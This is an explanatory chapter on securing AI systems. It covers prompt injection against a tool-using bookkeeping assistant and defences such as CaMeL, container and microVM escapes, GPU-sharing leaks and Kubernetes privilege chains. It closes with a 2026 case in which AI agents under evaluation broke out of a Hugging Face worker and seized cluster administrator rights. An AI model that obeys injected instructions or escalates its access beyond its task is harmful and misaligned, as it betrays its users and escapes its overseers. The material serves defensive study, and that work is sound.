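Prompt injection does more damage when the model can use tools. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI assistant can read her documents and mail and send messages for her. A dishonest supplier sends her a contract with hidden instructions for the assistant to find a message about her firm's bank details and send it to an outside address. She then asks the assistant to summarize the contract.

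1. The application fetches the contract with her login, and the document store confirms that she may read it.
2. The application adds the contract to the prompt, after her request.
3. The model follows the hidden paragraph and asks for a search of her mail. The application runs the search with her login, and the mail server allows it.
4. The model asks to send the message it found to the outside address. The server allows this too, because she may send mail to anyone.

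Every access check works correctly, but the supplier, who could only send her a document, obtains her private mail. The assistant has become a confused deputy, using her authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the assistant had no tools, the paragraph could only have spoiled the summary. Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which attacks of this general kind succeeded 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model.

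Software outside the model can limit the damage. The first precaution is to give the assistant no more access than its current user has. If it used a service account that could read every mailbox in the firm, the hidden paragraph could also cause it to read her colleagues' mail. Using her login prevents that, but not the theft in the example, which needs only her own permissions.

The assistant's permissions should therefore also depend on the task. To summarise a contract, it needs to read one file but not to search or send mail. A system called Progent lets developers write detailed rules for tool calls and enforces them outside the model, so text that misleads the model can't change them. Choosing the rules is difficult. If the firm blocks all mail to outside addresses, the bookkeeper can't use the assistant to answer her suppliers.

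### Tracking where values came from

CaMeL, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text, makes finer distinctions. When the bookkeeper asks for a summary, the planning model writes a program that opens the contract, passes it to the second model and displays the result. The program has no step for sending mail, so the hidden paragraph can't make it send any.

Some tasks do need mail. If she asks the assistant to send the contract to the lawyer named in it, the program must take the address from the contract, which the supplier wrote. The software that runs the program therefore labels each value with its sources. In a simple version, a value computed by a function f from x and y gets the labels of both:

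**L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)**

The address the second model extracts keeps the label "supplier's contract". Before sending anything, the software checks a policy. The policy might allow private files to go only to addresses the user typed or already had in her contacts. An unknown address from the contract fails this check, and the software can block the message or ask her whether to send it. As in Biba's model, information from an unreliable source stays unreliable after processing.

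The labels must also stay in place when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an instruction hidden in a database and returns it to the coordinating agent. The coordinating agent must treat the returned text as untrusted, even though it came from a trusted colleague's program.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether agents complete tasks and whether hidden instructions divert them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of useful work as "comparatively modest" and its security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences: limiting which tools are available, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

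A modest average cost may not apply to a particular office. If a share q of its tasks needs steps that the design forbids, and the assistant completes a share s of the rest, it completes

**(1 − q) × s**

of all tasks. With s = 90%, an office where q is 5% would get about 86% of its tasks done, but one where q is 40% would get only 54%. These values of q are invented, but an assistant that mostly works through an inbox could easily be closer to the second case. "Do what the client asks in this email" lets an outsider's text choose the next step, which is exactly what CaMeL prevents.

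*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. Better models should help when the planning model writes a faulty program for a task the design permits, but they won't help when the next steps must depend on untrusted text. A firm could let the assistant propose those steps and have the user approve each one, though people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The firm could also use the strict design only for tools that send data out or change records, and let the assistant work more freely when it has no access to private data.

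CaMeL controls which actions the assistant takes and where data goes, but not whether an answer is true. The supplier's paragraph could still make the second model report a false account number, and the bookkeeper might then send money to that account herself. RobustRAG can reduce this risk when several documents answer the same question. It gets a separate answer from each passage and combines them so that a limited number of corrupted passages can't change the result. It can't help when a contract is the only source for the account number.

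## From the container to the node

An attacker could get a program running in one of the accounting company's containers through a malicious model file or a flaw in the gateway. The outside contractors need neither, because the company lets them run their own programs on the cluster. To reach the rest of the node, the program has to get past limits that the shared kernel enforces.

### How Linux restricts a container

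Linux has no single feature called a container. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* explains that, to the kernel, a container is an ordinary process with a few extra pointers, and it uses the same scheduler and system call table as any other process. Edera sells stronger isolation, but its description is accurate. A program called the container runtime starts the process and uses kernel features to restrict it in several ways.

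| Mechanism | What it limits | Example for a contractor's program | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | What the process can see | It sees only its own files, processes and network addresses | The kernel still manages everyone's |
| Control groups | How much it can use | It gets two processors and 8 GB of memory | What it does with them |
| Capabilities | Which administrator's powers it holds | It can't change the node's network settings | System calls that need no special power |
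| System-call filter | Which requests it may make to the kernel | It can't ask the kernel to load a new module | Flaws in the calls that it may make |

Root, the administrator's account on Linux, traditionally had unlimited power. Linux now divides that power into about 40 capabilities, so a process can run as root inside a container and hold only a few of them. Docker's default system call filter blocks only about 44 of more than 300 calls, and Kubernetes applies no filter unless the operator asks for one.

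Moore (2026), in *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security*, defines a container escape as a violation of the container's boundary that allows unauthorised operations on the host, such as running code or reading its files. An escape can happen before the finished container runs. She cites, for example, a 2024 bug in Buildah and Podman, two tools for building container images, that let a container reach the host's files during the build.

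### Settings that remove the restrictions

An operator can undo most of these protections with a line or two in a pod's specification. Privileged mode gives a container every capability and access to the node's devices, and turns off the system-call filter. A root process in such a container can change the node almost as freely as an administrator.

A host mount gives a container access to a folder on the node's disk. Mounting a folder of training data as read-only does little harm, but if the container can write to a folder from which the node starts programs, code in the container can control what the node runs next.

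Access to the container runtime is just as dangerous, though less obviously so. The runtime runs as root and usually gives administrator rights to any program that can open its local connection, so a restricted container with that connection can request a second, unrestricted one. Operators can also let a container share the node's process list, which exposes other programs, or its network, which exposes services that only the node should reach.

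None of this requires a kernel flaw, because the configuration grants the permission, even if the person who wrote it didn't realize how much it included. Such grants are often justified in AI clusters, since the software that installs GPU drivers needs deep access to each node and monitoring tools read the node's folders. The accounting company can allow these few programs and have Kubernetes reject the same settings in all other pods.

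### Why a GPU widens the boundary

An ordinary web program needs little more than files and network connections. The assistant's inference server also needs the GPU, which the node controls through a driver that runs inside the kernel with full kernel privileges.

To use the GPU, the container needs libraries that match the driver's version and the device files through which programs talk to the driver. Programs send most of their commands to the driver through a single system call, so a filter that allows this call allows many different commands. The filter also can't inspect the data a command points to. Every GPU container can therefore reach a large amount of complicated, privileged code that a web program never uses.

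A program also has to put the device files and libraries into the container. On NVIDIA hardware this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The container itself must not have permission to do this work, so the toolkit runs as root on the node while it sets up containers built by strangers.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit

At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in this helper, listed in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-23266. NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later.

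A container starts from an image, a prebuilt package of files and settings for the program that will run inside it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the container standard also lets tools run helper programs, called hooks, at fixed points during startup, and that one kind of hook inherits the image's settings unless the hook's developers prevent it. NVIDIA's toolkit used that kind of hook and ran it as root on the node. Some of the settings affect how Linux starts a program, so the author of an image could use them to make the hook run other code with the same privileges.

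The toolkit's design relied on a trusted program on the host starting under trusted conditions. No access check failed, because the customer was allowed to supply an image and the toolkit was allowed to act as root. Hardy's compiler had the same problem when a user supplied a file name. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as an "untrusted search path", meaning that a program looks for its components in a place an outsider can control.

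The flaw has a severity of 9.0 out of 10. According to The Hacker News, NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, but NVIDIA's own range in the GCVE record ends at 25.3.0. The record also includes an assessment made for CISA, which found no exploitation as of 18 July 2025.

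Wiz also estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Wiz sells cloud security, and its figure counts every environment that contains a vulnerable toolkit, many more than those where an outsider could have exploited it. The flaw poses little risk to a company that runs only images it built itself, but it seriously endangered cloud services that run customers' images on shared GPUs, because one customer could have taken over the node and read the others' data and models.

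A firewall doesn't change that, since the malicious image arrives through the ordinary deployment process. Wiz advises first patching the hosts that run outsiders' images, and NVIDIA offered a setting that disables the vulnerable hook until the patch is applied. In 2024, Wiz had disclosed another flaw in the toolkit that allowed full host takeover, and it later disclosed a way around the fix. Given that history, the 2025 patch may not have removed the last such flaw.

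### Whether containers are still a security boundary

In September 2026 Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-powered security tools, announced that containers "are no longer a security boundary". It argued that AI systems now find kernel flaws and write exploits too quickly for defenders to keep up, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Depthfirst pointed to 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far that year.

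That number overstates the danger. Since 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned CVE numbers themselves, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security. Many of the flaws are in drivers for hardware that a given node doesn't have, only crash the machine, or need a permission that ordinary containers lack. CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026), a Russian article about virtualization, makes a similar objection to counting flaws and proposes asking where a successful attack ends and what authority the attacker has at that point.

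Still, an attacker needs only one flaw that allows an escape from a well-restricted container. If one in a thousand of the 5,976 did, there would be about six. We can't tell from the count whether the true share is higher or lower, but there are too many kernel fixes for an operator to study each one before deciding whether to install it.

Depthfirst had better evidence in a flaw of its own, CVE-2026-80521. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that it lets a program escape a container and become root on the host. The kernel's developers fixed it on 6 August, and Depthfirst released working exploit code on 22 September. On 23 September, 48 days after the fix, Ubuntu had still not shipped the patch for any affected release.

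The delay matters at least as much as the number of flaws. If k escape flaws become public each year at random times, and a node stays unpatched for w days after each, the share of the year in which it has at least one known hole is roughly

**1 − e^(−k × w / 365)**

If a node has six flaws a year, an invented figure, and the delay is 48 days, it is exposed about 55% of the time. Shortening the delay to one week cuts that to 11%. Installing a new kernel usually means restarting the node and moving its work elsewhere. This disrupts training jobs that have run for days, so operators are tempted to wait. Suppliers can be slow too. After a group of related flaws in the spring, AWS scheduled updates for several of its managed services between 19 and 26 May. Its ready-made machine images for deep learning were among the affected products.

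The best reply to Depthfirst also comes from those spring flaws. Red Hat (2026) warned that default controls probably wouldn't stop the exploit for the first of them, Copy Fail. When Copy Fail became public, a Red Hat engineer tried to break out of a container on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. He became root inside the pod almost immediately but still couldn't reach the host, Red Hat reported a couple of weeks later. By then researchers had disclosed four major flaws of this kind in about 14 days.

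The engineer's test shows that a kernel flaw doesn't necessarily let an attacker escape a container. An attacker who becomes root in a container may still lack the capabilities, files or system calls needed for the next step. However, Red Hat has an interest in this result because it sells OpenShift, and someone else might have succeeded where the engineer failed.

Another flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-72018, lets an attacker gain root access by overwriting 16 bytes of kernel memory. The security company XBOW found it using its AI system. According to Cybernews, the attacker first needs the system-wide capability to administer networks. Many privileged containers have this capability, but the attack can't start from a container without it.

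So containers still provide some boundary. An attacker in an unprivileged container on a patched node has to find a newer or rarer flaw to escape. That is often enough protection between teams in one company, but not against strangers' code. The accounting company could reasonably run its own gateway and inference server in containers on one node, but it should keep the contractors' programs off that node or isolate them with something stronger than a container.

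### Stronger isolation

The addition with the least overhead is a user namespace, which gives a container its own numbering of user accounts. A process that runs as root inside the container has only the rights of an ordinary, unprivileged account outside it. If the process gains access to a file on the node by mistake, it has no permission to change it. The container runs almost as fast, because the kernel handles system calls as before. But the container still shares the node's kernel, and an attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory can bypass restrictions based on account numbers.

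User namespaces can also weaken security. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists unprivileged users' ability to create them among the conditions that expose a system to one set of flaws, because a program that creates its own namespace can reach parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't. The safe arrangement is for the runtime to place the container in a user namespace and forbid the program inside from creating new ones.

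gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second program between the container and the kernel. This program answers most system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the real kernel, so an attacker has to defeat it before attacking the node. The extra step takes time. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues found that system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has since rewritten the parts responsible, so these figures are best taken as a warning about which operations suffer.

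An inference server would notice much less of this than a program that handles many files. If a share f of its time goes on system calls and gVisor makes them s times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

**(1 − f) + f × s**

With f at 2% and s at 2.2, running time rises by 2.4%. A training job that opens millions of small images is closer to the bad case. gVisor supports NVIDIA GPUs by forwarding approved commands to the node's driver, which limits the commands an attacker can try but still exposes the driver to attack.

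A virtual machine goes further and gives the program its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Software on the host called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep the guest's memory separate. KVM, the usual hypervisor on Linux, is part of the host's kernel. Virtual machines used to start slowly and use a lot of memory, so engineers built smaller ones, often called microVMs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) reported a microVM that starts running its application in as little as 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the guest uses. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine, and Kubernetes can use it like an ordinary container runtime.

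| Option | Kernel that answers the program | GPU access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's | Node's driver, set up by a host helper | None |
| Container with a user namespace | The node's | The same | Some setup work |
| gVisor | A substitute, which then calls the node's | Approved commands go to the node's driver | Slower system calls and file access |
| Kata | The guest's | The guest gets the GPU and runs its own driver | Memory for a second kernel, slower start |
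| Firecracker | The guest's | None in the original design | Few supported devices |

For AI work, the choice often depends on GPU support. With Kata, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's toolkit can both run inside the guest, so an attacker who exploits a flaw like CVE-2025-23266 gains root only in their own virtual machine. Firecracker deliberately supports very few devices, which is good for security and suits an agent that runs small programs, but rules it out for running the model itself.

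Separate kernels also help against network attacks. TechRadar's *Running your own Amnezia VPN server?* covers CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the code that accepts network connections, rated 9.8. A working exploit, which Anthropic said an unreleased Claude model had written, could take over a vulnerable server in about 53 minutes without a password. The node's kernel accepts connections for its containers, so an attacker who exploited this kind of flaw through a container would control the node. With a virtual machine, the guest kernel usually accepts the connections, and the attacker would control only the guest.

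*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products that run AI-written code, on measures such as exposure of the host, leaked information, past vulnerabilities and speed of patching. The three types of engine (ordinary container, substitute kernel and microVM) differ clearly on every architectural measure, while products of the same type do not. A buyer should therefore choose the type of engine before comparing products, though according to the study no single measure is enough to judge by.

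### The escape from Firecracker

In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in prizes to anyone who could break out of its sandboxes. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside it. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel as saying that "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary". Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai got through that boundary with a flaw now known as PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

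The flaw is in the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker or KVM. A virtual machine's network traffic passes through that kernel, and the guest can save work by leaving some of the packet processing to the host. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the host checked a packet, let instructions from the guest change it, and then still relied on the earlier check. This is the same mistake as a temporal gap, but it happens within a tiny fraction of a second. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces the underlying error to a 2008 version of Linux.

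Yibelo read the host's memory on Vercel's live service, about 32 bytes per packet, which Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* says Vercel confirmed. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) notes that he ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. According to iTnews, those tests ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that removes its privileges and confines it. Amazon tells operators to use the jailer in production.

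The jailer would have limited what the attacker could do after taking over the Firecracker process, but it might not stop every version of the attack. The host's kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and pwn.ai also reported controlled writes to that kernel's memory, which might let an attacker remove those restrictions. Nobody has publicly shown this against a jailed Firecracker.

According to press reports, the official advisories describe the flaw in the same way but rate its severity slightly differently. The Linux kernel team scored it 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999*, a hosting company's notice, reports that Red Hat also accepts in its advisory that the flaw could allow code to run on the host.

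AWS announced on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that customers needed to do nothing. But Vercel's leaking sandboxes ran on bare-metal machines rented from EC2. The likely explanation is that Amazon was referring only to hosts it runs itself, while customers who rent bare-metal machines run the host's kernel and have to patch it. Anyone else who rents such machines to build their own sandboxes would likely have to do the same.

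The kernel's developers accepted a fix on 8 October, but Gerke reports that the responsible developer regards it as an extra safeguard and plans a fuller check of incoming packets. By the end of the month, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had patched kernels, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on them. Nobody has confirmed a malicious attack, but pwn.ai found the flaw in three days with less than $700 of AI usage, so the next flaw may also be found quickly.

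Researchers broke other parts of the virtual-machine boundary in 2026. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* covers a flaw called Januscape, and TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes a later flaw on AMD processors. AWS published a bulletin on a bug that Anthropic had reported in Firecracker itself.

| Flaw | Location | Required condition | What an attacker could do |
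|---|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape | Host's network code | Code running in a guest with a common type of network device | Read host memory, and run code as root in a laboratory |
| Januscape | KVM | The host lets guests run their own virtual machines | Take over the host |
| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM on AMD | The same, and root in the guest | Read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory and write 32 bytes |
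| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Root in the guest and an optional device mode | Crash Firecracker, or possibly run code under further conditions |

Three of the four cases depend on a feature that an operator can leave off. Running virtual machines inside virtual machines is useful to some developers, but the accounting company's contractors don't need it, and turning the feature off closes both KVM flaws on ordinary hosts. A microVM guest still reaches far less of the host's code than a container does, but these cases mean that its host needs patches as promptly as a container node does.

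A microVM also does nothing about permitted network connections. Vercel points out that an agent running untrusted code can escape containment through one network path that the designers overlooked, without attacking the virtual-machine boundary. It therefore enforces its network rules on the host, outside the microVM, where the agent can't change them.

### Sharing a GPU

GPUs are expensive, and many programs use only part of one, so operators share them. Under time-slicing, the GPU switches rapidly between containers. Each container appears to have the whole GPU, but no memory or computing time is reserved for it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, time-slicing doesn't isolate the containers' memory or faults from one another. One contractor's program could fill the GPU's memory and stop the assistant from answering.

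Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU, splits one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. A heavy job in one partition doesn't slow the others much, and it can't use their memory. But the partitions come in fixed sizes. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 14 GB, which doesn't fit in a seventh of an 80 GB GPU. The model needs a partition of about 20 GB, and the GPU has room for at most four of those.

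Time-slicing leaks have happened on real hardware. Sorensen and Khlaaf found in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast area of memory. On an AMD card, they recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They didn't find the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked an NVIDIA card that two users shared in turns in *GPUHammer* (2025). They changed bits in memory by reading neighbouring locations very rapidly, and changing a single bit in a model's parameters could ruin the model's accuracy. Error-correcting memory stops the attack they showed, but somewhat reduces speed and memory capacity.

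Partitioning reduces these risks, but if the containers still share one driver in one kernel, an attacker who exploits the driver gains control of the whole node, whichever partition he started in. Putting each partition in its own virtual machine avoids this, where the hardware and the licence allow it. The accounting company can use time-slicing between its own test programs, but it should give the contractors a separate GPU or a partition inside a virtual machine.

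### When the node is the threat

The measures described so far protect the node from the container, but the container has no protection from the node. The kernel manages the container's memory, so anyone with root on the node can read customers' questions, the model's weights and any passwords the program holds. An ordinary virtual machine has the same weakness, because the hypervisor controls its memory. If the accounting company rents its nodes, it has to trust the cloud provider's staff and software, and it is exposed to anyone who compromises them.

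Confidential computing tries to remove the host from that list. Processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never sees. NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs extend the protection by encrypting the data that moves between processor and GPU, and by blocking the host from reading the GPU's memory. The company still needs to know that its program is really running on such hardware. For that the processor produces a signed report with a measurement, or hash, of the software that started in the virtual machine. The company's key server follows a simple rule:

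**release the model's key only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value**

The host holds the encrypted model file but can't decrypt it. If the host starts a modified virtual machine, the measurement changes and the key never arrives.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) benchmarked language models on the H100 and found that confidential computing slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and large models or long texts by almost nothing. Some of them worked for Phala, a company that sells such services, but the result makes sense. The slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, and once the weights are loaded, a model does a great deal of arithmetic for each word it receives or returns. A service that constantly loads different models would slow down more.

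The signed report proves that a key belonging to a genuine processor signed the measurement, but the company must assume that only the processor has that key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack that breaks this assumption. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered signing keys from Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report for a machine with no protection at all. The researchers also extended the attack to AMD's processors and to the reports used to verify NVIDIA's GPUs. In the same month, a group led from KU Leuven demonstrated *Battering RAM*, a related attack that targets an older type of memory and uses hardware costing about $50.

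Both attacks require physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against. Confidential computing is still useful against a criminal who takes over a node through a kernel flaw, because he can't attach a device to its memory. But a dishonest technician in the data centre has physical access, and so does a provider under orders from its government. A company worried about either should consider who owns the data centre as well as which processor the server uses.

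Even with encryption, the host can still switch off the virtual machine, deny it processor time, and observe when requests arrive and how long the encrypted answers are. The protection also doesn't help against the company's own software. If a malicious model file runs code inside the confidential virtual machine, that code can read the customers' questions, and the host can't see inside to detect it.

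## From one node to the cluster and its data

An attacker who gains root on one node of the accounting company's cluster can read the files and memory of every container on that node. The attacker may not need another software flaw to get further, because the node holds credentials that the rest of the cluster accepts, and often some that the cloud provider accepts too.

### What a node holds

Each node's kubelet uses the node's own cluster identity to ask the API server which pods to run. The node also holds a service account token for almost every pod on it, because Kubernetes gives pods these tokens by default. It keeps copies of its pods' Secrets, which are Kubernetes objects that store passwords, keys or similar data.

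A rented node usually has a cloud identity too. Amazon and other providers run a metadata service that a machine can contact to get temporary credentials. The node needs these to download container images or attach disks. A request from a container comes from the same machine, so the service answers it unless the operator has blocked the route. On Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, the same credentials also identify the node to the cluster. A container that gets them can therefore act as the node without escaping its isolation.

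### What the cluster lets an identity do

Kubernetes usually controls what an identity may do through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists permitted actions on kinds of object, such as reading pods or creating secrets. A binding grants the role to a person, a group or a service account, either across the whole cluster or within one namespace. A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the Linux namespaces that restrict a container. RBAC has no deny rules. An identity can do whatever any of its bindings allows, so an operator can't cancel a careless binding by adding a strict one.

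Nodes have tighter limits in a properly configured cluster. A kubelet can read secrets and request service account tokens only for pods assigned to its own node, and it can't start ordinary pods elsewhere. Root on one node therefore shouldn't give an attacker control of the cluster, but in practice this depends on which pods share the node. Storage drivers and monitoring tools often run on every node, and some have cluster-wide permissions that an attacker could gain by compromising any of those nodes.

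Permission to create pods is the easiest one for operators to underestimate. RBAC normally stops a user from writing a role with more permissions than she has, but it has no similar rule for pods. If she may create pods in a namespace, she can run one under any of its service accounts and attach any of its secrets, even if she may not read secrets directly. If nothing restricts the pod's settings, she can also make it privileged and mount the node's disk, which gives her root on the node. She can repeat this on other nodes, because a pod's specification can name the node it should run on.

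### Working out what an attacker can reach

An analyst can find these chains before an attacker does. She writes down what the attacker starts with, then a list of rules of the form A → b, meaning that someone who holds all the permissions in A can obtain permission b. Then she repeats one step:

**P(i+1) = P(i) ∪ {b : some rule A → b has A ⊆ P(i)}**

P(0) is the set of permissions the attacker starts with. Each pass adds everything that the current permissions allow the attacker to obtain, and the analyst stops when a pass adds nothing. The order in which the rules are applied does not affect the result, because gaining one permission never removes another.

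At the accounting company, one pod cleans the crawled pages and exported tickets before they enter the training set. Suppose a malicious file lets an attacker run code in that pod. The permissions below are invented, but none is unusual.

| Pass | What the attacker holds | What it lets him obtain | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code running in the data-processing pod | Write access to the training set, and the pod's service account token | The program writes its results there, and Kubernetes supplies the token |
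| 2 | The pod's token | Permission to create pods in the data team's namespace | The program starts extra workers on busy days |
| 3 | Permission to create pods in that namespace | Root on the node | No rule forbids privileged pods |
| 4 | Root on the node | The deployment program's token, and the node's cloud credentials | The deployment program runs on the same node |
| 5 | The deployment program's token | Permission to create pods in every namespace | It installs every team's software |
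| 5 | The node's cloud credentials | Write access to the model store | Someone granted write access where read access would have been enough |
| 6 | Permission to create pods in every namespace | The gateway's provider keys, the ticket database's password and customers' questions | New pods can use other teams' secrets or take over other nodes |

A seventh pass adds nothing. The attacker started with one permission and ended with twelve. At crossing 9 in the earlier table, the control plane relied on only the real deployment program using its token, which is no longer the case.

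The analyst can now remove one credential and recount the attacker's permissions. If a separate controller starts the extra workers and the data-processing pod gets no token, the attacker is left with two permissions, running code in the pod and writing to the training set. If the company instead removes the node's cloud credentials, the total falls only from twelve to eleven. The attacker can still get write access to the model store by starting a pod in the training job's namespace, because the training job needs that access to save its models.

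A kernel flaw that allows a container escape adds the rule that an attacker running code in any container can become root on its node. Removing the pod's token then no longer helps much, because the attacker can get the deployment program's token from the node. Moving the deployment program to another node would help in this case, but not in the original one, where the attacker could create pods and choose their nodes.

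The calculation treats every rule as certain to work and ignores the chance that somebody notices. It also can't find a path that depends on a rule the analyst left out. But it does show which credentials lie on every known path, and those are worth removing first.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers followed a chain much like this one through Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker, and that the intruders then took over nodes, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruders were OpenAI models under evaluation, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on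 27 July, gives a technical timeline covering about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

The two accounts differ a little on the entry point. The first account described two ways of running code on the worker. According to the timeline's summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, only the second method ran code. In the first method, a dataset's settings pointed to files on the worker's own disk, and the loader returned their contents, including the passwords and tokens in the pod's environment. In the second, the loader evaluated a template in the settings as code.

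Hugging Face had a check at this boundary. Elastic, a security company that matched the attack to its own detection rules, notes that the agent first tried to make the loader contact the cloud metadata service and failed, because the loader accepted only approved web addresses. The check covered remote addresses but not local paths. Once the agent could run code in the pod, it could contact the metadata service directly.

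That gave the agent the node's cloud credentials, which also worked as the node's identity in the cluster. The Italian IT company noze explains in its detailed summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that the agent used this identity to request fresh service account tokens. Elastic adds that these tokens belonged to storage drivers. The ordinary limits on nodes don't prevent this if the drivers have pods on the node, since a kubelet may request tokens for its own pods.

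Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the times of the next steps on Saturday 11 July, all in UTC. At 17:33 the agent was using the cloud credentials from outside to list networks, clusters and image registries. At 19:53 it created privileged pods with the nodes' disks mounted and became root, eventually on 11 nodes. Six minutes later it used a fixed password from the worker's environment to open an internal database. At 20:23 it read a single secret object containing 136 production keys.

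One of those keys let machines join the company's private network, and the agent used it to enrol a compromised node. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that the same object held the credential of an internal connector, which several clusters shared. The connector's account belonged to system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members bypass RBAC entirely, so an operator can't restrict them by changing roles or bindings. noze attributes the membership to a mistake made when the account was set up. At 22:43 the agent used the credential and became administrator of two clusters within one second.

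| Boundary | What was checked | What was assumed | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to processing worker | Remote addresses were on the approved list | Local paths were harmless, and settings held no code | The worker's secrets, then code execution |
| Worker to metadata service | The request came from the node | The node's own software had sent it | The node's cloud credentials |
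| Node identity to API server | The credentials were valid, and the node could request those tokens | The kubelet was asking | Storage drivers' tokens |
| API server to nodes | A role allowed pod creation across the cluster | Its holder would create only ordinary pods | Root on 11 nodes |
| One cluster to others | The shared credential was valid | Only the connector had it | Administrator rights elsewhere |
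| Cluster to private network | The network key was valid | A build machine was joining | A route to internal services |
| Cluster to source code | A GitHub app's token was valid | Hugging Face's own automation was using it | Write access to code |

After the first row, the attack mostly used valid credentials and permissions that Hugging Face had already granted, as trackr.live points out. Kim and colleagues would probably class most of these rows as identity gaps. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* argues that no single weakness made the attack work, and that the real change is how little effort it now takes to find a sequence that joins several weaknesses. Delinea sells access-management tools, but the record supports its argument. About 44% of the actions fell on that Saturday, and only a little over five hours passed between the first outside use of the cloud credentials and administrator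 access. An agent can test the rules of a reachability calculation on the live system faster than most companies could write them down.

The agent also read a private key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens, and could then make valid tokens for itself. Intelliway reports that the agent enrolled on the private network 181 times over the whole campaign, each time under a random name. noze reports that the agent reached 181 devices, which would be a much wider intrusion. Both figures may refer to the same entries, because each enrolment adds a device to the network.

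The agent took little by comparison. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from the tests it was taking. It also read records of search queries on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and reported that its published packages and container images were clean.

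Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and introduced stricter rules on which pods its clusters accept. According to noze, the company also blocked pods from reaching the metadata service. Several monitoring tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of those warnings or connected them in time. Hugging Face therefore changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes, any day of the week.

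### The same path in other systems

Much of this was already known from research Wiz published in April 2024. Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and ran it on Hugging Face's hosted inference service. From the pod running the model, Wiz's researchers reached the metadata service, took on the node's identity and read secrets belonging to other pods on the node. Wiz advised blocking pods from the metadata service. Two years later, the agent took the same step from a different part of the platform. Fixing a path in one service evidently isn't enough if similar pods elsewhere keep the same access.

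Wiz also ran code while Hugging Face was building an image for a Space, and found that the credential for storing that image could also be used to overwrite any image in a shared internal registry.

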